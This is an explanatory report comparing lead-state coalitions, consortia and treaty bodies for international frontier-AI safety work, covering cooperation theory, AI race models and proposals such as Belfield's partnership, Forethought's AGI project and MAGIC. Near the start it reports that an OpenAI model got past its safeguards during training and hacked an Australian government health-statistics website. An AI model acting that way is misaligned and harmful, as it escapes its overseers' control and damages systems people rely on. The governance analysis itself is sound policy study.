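# How States Can Organise Joint Work on Frontier AI Safety: Lead-State Coalitions, Consortia and Treaty Bodies

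## The three forms and how they differ

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. These systems write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. A few companies, most of them American or Chinese, build them for users almost everywhere. Since 2023 several governments have set up public bodies, called AI institutes, to test these systems for dangerous abilities. These governments have also looked for ways to manage the risks together. They can follow one leading state, link their institutes in a consortium, or set up a body by treaty.

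The argument for joint work starts with how easily harm crosses borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) pointed out that people can use AI products from abroad and that accidents and misuse abroad have effects at home, so national regulation may fail even inside the country that adopts it. This was mostly a forecast in 2023, but in October 2026 The Straits Times reported, in *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, that an OpenAI model had got past its safeguards during training and hacked an Australian government website for health statistics. An Australian rule on which models may be sold there would not have prevented this, because the model was still in training and its developer was American. The same month, governments and companies around the world took websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP,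 a widely used programming language.

Holding back at home also gains a state little time. Britain's AI Security Institute found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, perform about as well on cyber tasks as the closed frontier models of four to seven months earlier. One example is GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. The figures cover only cyber skills, but they suggest that a state that makes its own developers withhold a dangerous ability gains only months, unless developers elsewhere withhold it too. Ho and colleagues add that the geopolitical gains from rapid AI development make states reluctant to regulate alone.

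States are not equally exposed, though. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review of proposals for new bodies, lists relying on one country's domestic law as an alternative to creating a new body. Export controls on AI chips directly affect foreign developers, and rules in a large market can spill over into others. A state that hosts the developers or the chip makers can therefore protect other states through its own law, but most of them cannot do the same for it. This inequality causes much of the disagreement about how to organise joint work.

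### Definitions and five questions

In a lead-state arrangement, one state sets the terms, controls the key resource (models, chips or testing capacity) and can act without the others' consent. A consortium is a group of institutes or governments that pool work under agreed rules while each keeps its own chain of command. A treaty body is an organisation that states create by binding agreement. It has its own organs, and the agreement sets out its powers.

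Most of the literature sorts institutions by what they do. Ho and colleagues describe four models: a commission to build scientific consensus, an organisation to set standards and perhaps monitor compliance, a partnership to spread access, and a project for safety research. *International AI Institutions* sorts forty-nine proposals into seven functional models. Sorting by function does not show who is in charge. A joint safety research project could be one government's laboratory with foreign guests, a set of national laboratories that share results, or an organisation with its own treaty, like the European physics laboratory CERN. Five questions about power, money and membership distinguish these cases.

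| Question | Lead-state arrangement | Consortium | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | The lead state's government, after whatever consultation it chooses | Members jointly on shared work, usually by consensus; each alone on everything else | The organs that the treaty names, under its voting rules |
| Who reports to whom? | Partners to the lead state's agency, and that agency to its own head of government | Each institute to its own ministry | Staff to a director, and the director to a board or assembly of member states |
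| Who pays? | Mostly the lead state, with contributions from partners | Each member for its own institute, plus a small common budget if any | Member states, usually by an agreed formula |
| Who may join or leave? | The lead state invites and excludes; a partner may leave but loses the resource | Members admit newcomers by agreement; any member may leave at will | States that accept the treaty's terms; they leave by the procedure in the text, often after a notice period |
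| What happens to a rule-breaker? | The lead state can cut off access, and the partner has no appeal | Other members stop sharing, and the rule-breaker's reputation suffers | Whatever the text provides, from a public finding to suspension |

The entries describe pure cases, and the treaty column covers the widest range because a treaty can contain any terms that enough states will sign. *International AI Institutions* leaves open even the choice between consensus and simple majority. The row on leaving needs a qualification. A lead state's partner is legally free to leave at any time, but it has little practical freedom to do so if its hospitals and banks run on the leader's models. The lead state can break its own rules without consequence, since nobody else controls the resource.

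### A dangerous finding one week before release

Suppose an evaluator with pre-release access to a model finds that the model can break into an electricity grid's control systems without expert help. The company is based in another country and plans to release the model in seven days. Its chief executive can cancel the release at any time, and might do so after one phone call. The form of cooperation matters if the chief executive refuses or wants more proof than anyone can produce in a week.

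In the simplest lead-state arrangement, the company's home country is the leader. The evaluator tells the director of the partner institute, who calls the lead state's testing agency. Officials there repeat the test and brief an adviser to the head of government, who then asks or orders the company to wait. All this could happen in two days. The last step is realistic because, according to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), the US government has demonstrated that it can have American models withdrawn from service. But the finding can stall with the adviser, who has to weigh it against the cost of a delay to the national industry. The evaluator's own government has no part in that decision and no right to an answer.

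In a consortium, the evaluator reports to the institute's director and the director reports to a minister, but neither has authority over a foreign company. The director therefore has to send the finding to the institute in the company's home country, which the terms of the company's access agreement may forbid. Even if the terms allow it, the receiving institute has agreed only to pool work, not to act on findings. Its director chooses whether to take the matter to a minister, who may lack the legal power to issue an order. The process is likely to stall at the handover between the two institutes, because their technical staff can agree on every detail of the test but cannot order anyone to act on the result.

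Under a treaty body, the evaluator works for the organisation. The evaluator's report goes to the head of inspections and then to the director-general, who notifies the company's home state and calls a board meeting. The home state's delegate disputes the method and asks for a second test. If the board votes for a halt, the home state must carry out the decision, and its regulator orders the company to stop. The seven days could run out before the board has met, heard the objection and reached a majority. The treaty's drafters could avoid that by letting the director-general order a provisional halt, provided that states agree in advance to let an official impose one on their own companies.

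All three routes rely on the company's home state taking part. If that state has not joined, a treaty does not bind it and a consortium has no counterpart there to contact. A lead state may still have some leverage if it controls something the company needs, such as chips.

### Binding commitments, delegation and legitimacy

The home state's duty to obey the board comes from a binding commitment, which states accept under international law, normally by ratifying a treaty. A state that breaks it commits a legal wrong, and the other parties may demand redress. A non-binding commitment, such as a summit declaration, creates political expectations but no legal duty. Binding commitments are not always enforceable, since many treaties provide no penalty. *International AI Institutions* describes informal, non-binding norms, often called soft law, as less precise and less enforceable than hard law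 but still able to carry force and gain adoption. It also notes that US policy has shifted from treaties towards non-binding agreements. This makes the US, which has most of the leading developers, less likely to join a treaty on AI.

A treaty binds states, but a state still needs domestic law to bind a company. Promises that companies make directly to a government can also be voluntary. In the White House accord of September 2026, leading American developers agreed to work with "independent auditors", according to Hindustan Times in *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The Associated Press found in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) that the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

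The director-general's power to order a halt would be an example of delegation, in which states grant a body authority to act on their behalf. States may delegate only fact-finding, or decisions as well. They usually keep some control over the body through its budget, its appointments and the limits of its mandate. A consortium involves little delegation, because each institute lends staff and shares results but keeps its own authority. Partners in a lead-state arrangement mostly defer to a power that the leader already has, which differs from delegation because they did not grant that power and cannot withdraw it.

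Why anyone should accept a decision to stop a release is a question of legitimacy, which has two senses. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to set rules for others, for instance because those affected consented, or because it is competent and accountable for its decisions. It is legitimate in the sociological sense if people believe it has this right. A body can have one kind of legitimacy without the other. A lead state might be widely trusted even though no foreigner ever had a vote on its decisions, and governments might ignore a treaty body with impeccable procedures. Surveys and exercises can measure whether people believe a body is legitimate, but not whether that belief is justified.

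### Whom the existing institutes answer to

UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, is a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it formally reports to that department's ministers. In practice it also has a line to the Prime Minister. Until the end of September 2026, its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Two months later, the institute's directors wrote to the Prime Minister directly (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They warned that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to control them, though they were highly uncertain about the latter (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham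 warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*).

That is close to a real instance of the hypothetical case, except that the warning was general rather than specific. After the warning reached him, Burnham asked the companies to be transparent, offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation and called for international agreement, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He did not order anything. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had pointed out in July that UK AISI has strong technical staff but depends on voluntary cooperation from companies. MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026) summarises the Ada Lovelace Institute's proposed remedy, a regulator that could compel access to models and set conditions for their release. In Britain, then, a finding can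 reach the top of the reporting line without leading to binding action.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), within the Commerce Department. By October 2026 the government had renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using the administration's new term for AI in general. It tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It formally reports through NIST to the Commerce Secretary, but in practice this seems to be changing. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three senior CAISI officials would move there and answer to the president's science and technology director and the National Cyber Director. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked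 to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, though they are consistent with each other. Critics fear that political staff could alter or tone down findings to suit the industry, while others expect the centre to gain prominence and perhaps money.

CAISI has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent head. It also has no statute of its own. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a bill to establish the centre in law, which had got as far as a House committee's approval in June. For foreign partners, these limits matter less than one of the tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, which is to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments".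 A foreign institute that sends CAISI a worrying result is sending it to an office that may also have to oppose regulation by that institute's own government.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. It works under the EU's AI Act, which puts the Commission in charge of supervising developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine one that refuses. Member states have thus given a common body a power that UK AISI and CAISI lack. The power covers only the European market, so a company could comply there and still release the model elsewhere.

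Real arrangements tend to mix the three forms. For example, NIST lists joint work by the British and American institutes, UK AISI and CAISI. They share testing while each keeps its own ministry and chain of command, as in a consortium. But many of the important models belong to American companies, and only the US government has shown that it can take them out of service, so the arrangement also resembles a lead-state coalition.

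Evidence on how the three forms perform comes from theory, published designs, historical cases, statistics on treaties and organisations, exercises and surveys, and the record of the AI arrangements. No one source is enough, because theories and designs are largely untested on AI, the older cases and the statistics concern other problems, participants in exercises have nothing real at stake, and the AI record covers only about three years.

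## What theories of cooperation predict

When one country makes a frontier AI model safer, people elsewhere benefit whether or not their governments helped to pay. Economists call such a benefit a public good because nobody can keep others from enjoying it, and one state's benefit doesn't reduce what is left for the rest. Each state therefore has a reason to free-ride, that is, to rely on others' restraint without restraining itself. No world government can force a state to contribute, so a joint arrangement lasts only while the members it needs prefer to stay. Some theorists think free-riding can be overcome by a leader who pays for everyone, some by rewards that only members receive, and others by organisations that can catch cheats.

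### A leader or a small group

Hegemonic stability theory is the main argument for relying on a leader. Keohane (1982), in *The demand for international regimes*, described it as the view that strong regimes, meaning rules that states actually follow, develop more easily when one state holds most of the power. Its supporters had in mind two periods of unusually open trade, under British leadership in the late nineteenth century and under American leadership around 1950. The economist Charles Kindleberger argued that a stable world economy is a public good and that only a dominant state gains enough from it to bear the cost.

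*The limits of hegemonic stability theory* (Snidal, 1985) separates a benevolent version of the theory from a coercive one. A benevolent leader pays for the public good and lets smaller states enjoy it for free. In frontier AI, it would test models at its own expense and send every government the results. A coercive leader makes smaller states contribute, which in frontier AI could mean supplying chips or models only to governments that adopted its rules. The United States does not fit the benevolent version well, since its testing centre has a much smaller budget than the British one.

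Snidal pointed out that both versions assume that the issue is a public good and that states cannot act collectively. If they can, a small group may replace the leader. Suppose that a shared testing programme costs 12 a year. One state gains 15 from it, so it runs the programme alone and the others free-ride. Later the leader's gain falls to 7, and no state will pay the whole cost. If two other states gain 5 each, the three together gain 17. They could split the cost as 5, 3.5 and 3.5 and all come out ahead, provided each knows that the programme would end without its contribution. Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, agreed with Snidal that cooperation can survive a leader's decline, but they thought his argument for this was unsound and offered a different model.

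The condition in this example is hard to meet, because each of the three has to believe that the other two would stop. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony*, a study of great-power cooperation, argues more generally that a few great powers can do a leader's job together only if an institution shapes how they behave, since otherwise mistrust and poor information get in the way. A consortium of the states with the most advanced developers could therefore replace a leader, but it would need firmer rules than institutes need for pooling their test results.

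*Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* (Gowa 1989) examines three challenges to the theory. One is Snidal's point about small groups. Critics also doubted that free trade was a public good, since countries can shut each other out of their markets, and that a rational leader would supply it, since a dominant state might gain more by exploiting its position. Both doubts apply to AI, because a government can withhold chips, models and test results from particular states, and a leader that can charge for them has less reason to give them away. The theory therefore supports a lead-state arrangement only while the leader's interests match those of its partners.

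### Why large coalitions unravel

Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, explained why Snidal's small group is unlikely to grow until every state has joined. He studied agreements that no third party can enforce, using one model of which states join and another in which the same states interact repeatedly. In both models, such agreements can do little.

The first model has ten equal states, each of which can hold back risky AI development. A unit of restraint by any state is worth 1 to every state, including itself. A state that chooses restraint q loses q²/2, so each further unit brings a larger loss than the last. A state that considers only itself stops at q = 1, because it would lose more than it gained from any further restraint. Members of a coalition of k states count the benefit to all members, so each chooses q = k, while outsiders still choose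 1. Total restraint is therefore k² + (10 − k), and a state's payoff is this total minus its own loss.

| Members (k) | Total restraint | A member's payoff | Its payoff if it leaves | Gain from leaving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 10 | 9.5 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 11.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 14 | 15.5 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 21.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 100 | 50 | 81.5 | 31.5 |

A member that leaves cuts its restraint from k to 1 and saves (k² − 1)/2. Because the coalition is now one member smaller, each remaining member also cuts its restraint by one unit, so total restraint falls by 2(k − 1). The leaver's net gain is therefore (k² − 4k + 3)/2. This is zero for a coalition of three and positive for any larger one, so no coalition of more than three is stable. The formula does not depend on the total number of states, so the limit would be the same among two hundred. In the ten-state case, a coalition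 of three secures only about 12% of what all ten could gain by cooperating.

One remedy would be to threaten that everyone will stop if anyone leaves. Leaving the coalition of ten would then give a state 9.5 instead of 50, so it would stay. But the threat is hard to believe, because if a state did leave, the other nine would each get 41.5 by carrying on without it and only 9.5 by stopping. Barrett's second model therefore allows only punishments that the punishers would not prefer to renegotiate.

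The limit of three depends on the costs and benefits the model assumes. A text from the FAO, the United Nations' food and agriculture agency, works through Barrett's first model and lists alternatives in which the stable number ranges from no states to all of them. Among many states, however, a large coalition forms only when full cooperation would achieve little more than each state acting alone. Barrett (1998), in *A Theory of International Co-operation*, later found that even three countries can be too many to sustain cooperation on some problems, while two hundred can sustain it on others. The number three is therefore less dependable than the prediction that a treaty open to every state will require little of its members unless something else keeps them in.

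States are also far from equal in AI. Most have no frontier developers, so they have hardly any restraint to offer and can join or leave without changing the total. Perhaps only two or three states matter to the calculation. The model predicts that two equal states would both sign, because each gets 2 by cooperating and 1.5 otherwise. Barrett's assumptions also imply that a state with much more at stake will act without any agreement, like Snidal's benevolent leader. If one of the ten states gains 5 from each unit of restraint instead of 1, it chooses q = 5 on its own and raises every other state's payoff from 9.5 to 13.5.

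The FAO text notes that when countries are unequal, several different coalitions may be stable, and members' efforts depend on how they divide the burden. *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (2026) describes a 2019 model in which countries can support a coalition without joining it, and some stable outcomes include such supporters. In AI, these could be states that have no developers to restrain but pay for testing or lend staff.

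Barrett's model also adds up each state's restraint, so three careful states among ten make the world somewhat safer even if the other seven are careless. This assumption suits risks that grow with the number of dangerous models in use. It fits badly if a single reckless developer could cause a disaster, because a coalition of three would then achieve almost nothing. But a state that expected its own departure to cause the disaster would have a strong reason to stay.

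### Rewards for members only

The last column of the table also shows how large a members-only benefit must be to hold together a coalition of each size. If membership brings a benefit worth 1.5 that outsiders cannot have, four states stay in. Keeping all ten takes a benefit of 31.5, which is large compared with a member's payoff of 50 from everyone's restraint. In AI, the benefit could be advanced chips, early access to models, or warnings about security flaws that a new model has found. The United States controls much of the first two.

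Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, proposed a similar scheme for climate policy that penalises outsiders instead of rewarding members. Club members would price carbon emissions at or above an agreed minimum and charge the same percentage tariff on every import from non-members. He modelled 15 regions under 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, and no region joined without a tariff. At a carbon price of $25 a ton, a tariff of around 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of about 5% to secure more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, most regions preferred to stay out and accept the tariff, which hardly hurt them because the club had few members.

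In his example, the United States is deciding whether to join a club that already includes the other rich countries. At $25 a ton and no tariff, joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off than staying out. With a 4% tariff, joining would leave it $44.1 billion a year better off. The tariff changes the result because, by joining, the US avoids $15.6 billion in trade losses and gains $36.7 billion by charging tariffs on the countries still outside. Small tariffs benefit the country that charges them, so members want to impose the penalty. This makes their threat credible, unlike the one in Barrett's model.

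A ban on chip sales lacks this advantage, because it costs the seller income. The seller's government may still accept the loss, but if its motive is to slow a rival rather than to enforce the agreement, it may keep the ban even if the rival complies. Rewarding members with chips helps them build the more capable systems that the agreement is meant to restrain. Withholding security warnings from non-members costs little money, but an unrepaired flaw in a non-member's hospitals or banks can harm members too, so a club would be unwise to reserve the most serious warnings for itself.

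Nordhaus also assumed that revised trade law would prevent outsiders from retaliating, and he warned of the danger to the trading system. A large AI power outside a club could restrict mineral exports or build its own chips. Proposals for AI have still borrowed the club idea. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews incentives that include a shared laboratory for members and a ban on trade in AI products with states that lack a safety certificate. A lead state can offer such rewards most easily because it already controls them. A treaty body could offer them only if the states that own the chips and models gave it a say over who receives them.

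### Rules and delegation

If states receive AI chips in return for cooperating, somebody has to decide whether each state has qualified. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) treats the design of institutions as a set of choices that states make to solve particular problems. It considers who may join, how many issues the institution covers, how much it does centrally, how members control it and how easily they can change its terms. The paper predicts narrow membership and more centralisation when members have strong reasons to cheat. It also predicts more centralisation when members cannot see what others are doing, and more flexible terms when nobody knows how the problem will develop.

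Frontier AI has all of these features, so the predictions partly conflict. States need a central inspectorate with firm powers because training runs can be secret, but they also need terms they can revise or escape because progress is fast and unpredictable. The theory suggests a small body that inspects centrally and revises its rules often. It also predicts that states which contribute more will demand more control, so the states that host the main developers would be reluctant to join an AI body with equal votes.

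In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Abbott and Snidal asked how binding an arrangement should be. They treat an agreement as softer when its obligations are less binding, its rules are less precise, or a third party has less authority to interpret and apply those rules. Hard law makes promises more credible, but it takes longer to negotiate and leaves states less freedom of action. Soft law suits states that are unsure of the consequences or unwilling to accept limits on their security policy. On this reasoning, governments that are unsure about AI will begin with a consortium or a declaration. Some may accept firmer duties once they know more, although the argument does not guarantee this.

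Principal-agent theory deals with what happens after states (the principals) delegate a task to an organisation (their agent). *Delegation and Agency in International Organizations* (2006), edited by Hawkins, Lake, Nielson and Tierney, collects work on why states delegate and how they keep control. States delegate to gain expertise or to make their promises more credible, but the agent may pursue its own aims or work less hard than they would like. States can limit this through the agent's budget, appointments and mandate, but each control also reduces the independence that made the agent useful.

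An AI inspectorate would face a severe form of this trade-off. If its director can order a provisional halt without waiting for a board, the inspectorate can act within a week, but its members have to trust one official with a decision worth billions. If every order needs the members' approval, the state that hosts the company can delay it. A lead-state arrangement avoids the problem of many principals because its testing agency answers to one government, but partners depend on an agency they neither appoint nor pay. A consortium delegates so little that the problem hardly arises.

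### Races between rivals

In Barrett's model, a state that leaves an agreement gains only by saving costs, but a state that breaks an AI agreement may also gain power over the states that keep it. *Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can spend effort on safety or go faster, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. More teams and greater hostility between them can increase the danger. The danger also grows when teams know more about each other's capabilities, because a team that knows it is slightly behind can cut just enough safety to overtake. In a later model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, summarised in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms likewise shifts them towards speed.

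The finding on information may not count against a consortium that exists to share it, because teams in the race model choose their safety level once and cannot react to what their rivals do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, and both firms risk losing everything once the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race when the risk is low, the leader slows down when it is high, and either outcome can last when it is in between. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Information can therefore support restraint between rivals who can respond to each other, even though it can make a one-off race more dangerous.

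Their model also gives a simple test of whether two equal firms would both do better by keeping pace with safety than by racing forever. The yearly hazard of disaster has to exceed the extra profit growth from racing. If racing raised each firm's profits by 20% a year and keeping pace raised them by 10%, the hazard would have to exceed 10% a year. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. Governments also care about deaths and lost power, which would lower the threshold, but they may value a military lead above any profit.

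*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose between pausing work on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, and racing at a 15% risk of catastrophe. If both fear a loss of control enough, both pause. If they fear a rival's victory more, both race, which is most likely when they are nearly level. Between these extremes, both may want a joint pause but worry about being the only one to stop, or the leader may pause while the laggard keeps going because it sees a chance to overtake.

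The three forms suit different versions of this problem. When both states want a pause but don't trust each other, a consortium that verifies each side's conduct might be enough. A determined laggard is more likely to respond to a leader that controls its chip supply. When both prefer racing, no form helps unless it changes the rewards. The model has not been peer reviewed, and it does not establish which situation the world is in. Its optimistic result also follows quite directly from allowing the harm of a catastrophe to exceed any benefit of victory, which earlier race models did not do.

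How long an agreement can hold depends on how soon a state can detect and answer cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) examines a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. In its example, a state's payoff is 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it secretly advances and nobody responds in time, and 1 if both race. Monitoring has to catch cheating often enough to deter it, yet cost no more than the 1.5 that each state gains from pausing over racing. With these numbers, the agreement works as long as the victim has at least 6.9 months to respond. At first, a follower that cheats needs 12 months to catch up, but both sides keep adding computing power during the pause, so this time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unworkable from the start.

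Slow institutions leave a state less time to respond, because Gan subtracts the time it needs to restart its own programme. His example sets this delay at zero. If a treaty allowed members to restart only after a board had spent two months reviewing the evidence, the initial 12 months would shrink to ten. Deterrence is also harder between equals. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take more monitoring than either state would pay for. Barrett's optimism about two equal states therefore does not apply to two equal rivals. Even where the agreement works, deterrence requires only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time, so a state that cheated anyway would probably succeed. Racing also remains a possible outcome in all these cases.

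Technical enforcement could reduce the gain from cheating. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes devices that would make AI chips follow agreed rules. In its simple model, an agreement is stable if a state that cheated would have at most a 75% chance of winning the AI race, if states put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 10% or more, and if they consider victory less than 1.5 times as good as the existing balance of power. Its companion paper, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), adds that states could abandon an agreement more suddenly if it relied on verification alone. A treaty body using such devices would control some of the hardware as well as inspect it, so states would have to delegate much more power to it.

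### Whether states see the risk as shared

All of these models take the states' preferences as given. Gan writes that he has no evidence to guide the values he assigns to survival and strategic control. Roussel and colleagues take the 15% risk in their model from surveys of researchers, but a government acts on its own estimate. They see signs of rising concern in open letters and a 2023 YouGov poll in which 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI might cause human extinction. Neither the letters nor the poll shows what a president or a party leadership would give up for a pause.

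Two governments can also read the same agreement differently. If one fears losing control of AI and the other fears only losing the race, the first will see a joint pause as protection and the second will see it as a chance to catch up. Evidence from tests that both sides trust might resolve this disagreement, but more inspectors would not.

Most of the theories also treat each state as a single actor. In practice, a government may sign an agreement that its companies resist or its successor abandons, and a safety institute may be convinced of a danger that its ministers doubt. Barrett's formula gives the benefit that would keep ten equal states together, but it cannot be used to predict whether the officials who receive a warning would see the danger as their own country's problem.

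## Published designs: who would command, vote and pay

Theories of cooperation reduce an institution to a few quantities, such as the benefit that only members receive. People who draft blueprints have to name a council, divide the votes, say who pays and decide what happens to a state that breaks the rules. Readers can then check whether the parts fit together. A design meant to protect allies from American control, for example, fails to do so if the United States can amend it alone. Readers cannot tell from the text whether states would sign or obey it, and most drafters admit that they are writing for political conditions that do not exist yet.

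Ho and colleagues' four models give each institution one main job, so the body that sets standards is separate from those that spread access or support research. Several later, more ambitious designs have one organisation build the most capable AI while its members stop everyone else from doing so. Control of such an organisation would be worth far more than control of a standards body, so its voting rules matter more.

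### American command and allied money

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership in which the US government, its democratic allies and companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI would train frontier models together. His first reason was cost. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP (floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps), 10,000 times as many as GPT-2. He thought training compute could grow by the same factor again by 2030, using a data centre that cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Few companies could risk that much, but several governments could spread the debt over their budgets.

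Belfield considers three ways for the partners to vote: by consensus, with one vote per state, or with extra votes for states that pay more. He thinks all three are unlikely, because each risks either deadlock or the US being outvoted. The US government would therefore decide, after notifying or consulting the others. The computing clusters would be on American soil, guarded by US security agencies. Allies and companies could object and could always withdraw.

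Belfield's closest precedent is the F-35 fighter, though he concedes that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending. Allies paid different amounts and got different degrees of access to the technology and different places in the delivery queue. In the AI version, people in member states could use the trained model over the internet, or a licensed company or public agency in each country could hold a copy. The partnership would not ban private rivals, but chip makers would sell it their best chips first, and perhaps eventually sell them only to it, so other developers would have to join or make do with smaller models.

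Belfield ranks this project against a private one and a purely American one on seven criteria. It comes first on five, including legitimacy and safety, but second on security and last on feasibility. The ranking is his own judgement and leaves out a joint project with China, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which the research group Forethought published as unfinished work, would give allies votes. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means an AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. The project would copy Intelsat, the organisation that the United States and its allies founded in 1964 to run communications satellites. The project's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea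 and Germany. Other states, including China, and large companies could buy in later, but the companies would not get votes.

Votes would be proportional to shares, with the United States holding 52% and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, meaning those that do not train frontier models without permission or attack members. The remaining 23% would be for sale. If the 10% is given away free, the United States would pay $520 billion of a $900 billion programme, the other founders $150 billion and later buyers $230 billion. A programme of this size is plausible on Forethought's assumptions, since it expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue.

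A simple majority settles ordinary questions, so the United States could settle them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These include choosing the company that builds the AI, deploying a model, and releasing its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). The nine founders together have 67%, barely enough, so if one with an average share objected, the rest would need support from other countries.

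This limit on American power could fail if companies bought the whole 23%. Their shares carry no votes, so if only voting shares counted, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%. It could then take every major decision alone, including amending the treaty. Other countries would need to buy just over one of the 23 percentage points to prevent this. The main proposal has a second safeguard, the consent of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine), but the draft treaty in its appendix omits it. The draft also puts half of the computing power on US territory and half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is a founding member, so it could lawfully host both halves.

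Better drafting would fix these problems. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States began with 60.1% of the votes in the satellite organisation, but important decisions needed a further 12.5% from other members. A similar rule would protect allies no matter how many shares companies bought. Smaller founders could also miss out on a board seat, because only countries with more than 1% of the investment get one. If the eight divided their 15% in proportion to their economies, New Zealand's share would be well below 1%.

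### Laboratories that states would share

Many proposals for a shared laboratory use CERN's name but differ on which of its other features to copy. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) distinguishes five concepts of a "CERN for AI" and finds no consistent view of its form, function or purpose. The paper suggests comparing them with Porter's five forces, a business tool for assessing existing competitors, new entrants, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and customers. For a shared laboratory, the suppliers would include a handful of chip makers, and the substitutes would include commercial models that members can already rent. The tool could help a finance ministry decide whether such a laboratory is worth the money, but it was made for companies and does not address how governments should divide the votes.

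The International Center for Future Generations' *CERN for AI* calls for €30–35 billion over three years for a European laboratory. By Belfield's estimates, this would buy roughly one computing cluster for the generation of models he expected around 2028. In a companion piece, *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, the centre proposes that member countries and companies hold shares and receive dividends from the models the laboratory sells. Dividends could make the cost easier to defend at home. They would also give the members who supervise the laboratory a reason to want its models on the market early. Forethought's design has the same conflict of interest.

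The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes a partnership of "bridge powers", which it expects to win trust through strong data protection and the rule of law. The partners would keep their sovereignty and gain more influence over global AI governance by acting together. But pooling money does not by itself create a common authority. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* notes that CERN rests on a binding convention between governments, and argues that the Commission's AI initiatives fall far short of what Europe needs.

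*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) is the most detailed plan for a single world laboratory. It proposes that only one institution in the world be allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would order cloud-computing companies to block any training run above a set size, for which the paper suggests 10²⁴ FLOP. Member states would also check each other's enforcement and withhold AI chips, chip designs and manufacturing equipment from states that stayed out or broke the rules. Specialised systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, could continue as before.

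MAGIC's researchers would begin with models about as capable as GPT-4 and try to build safer versions. They would move to more capable models only after proving the earlier ones safe. If they couldn't, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The site would be in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, and its sensitive systems would not be connected to the internet. Staff could go to prison for revealing secrets. Every member state would share the benefits, beginning with scientific discoveries, but only selected researchers could take part in the most advanced work.

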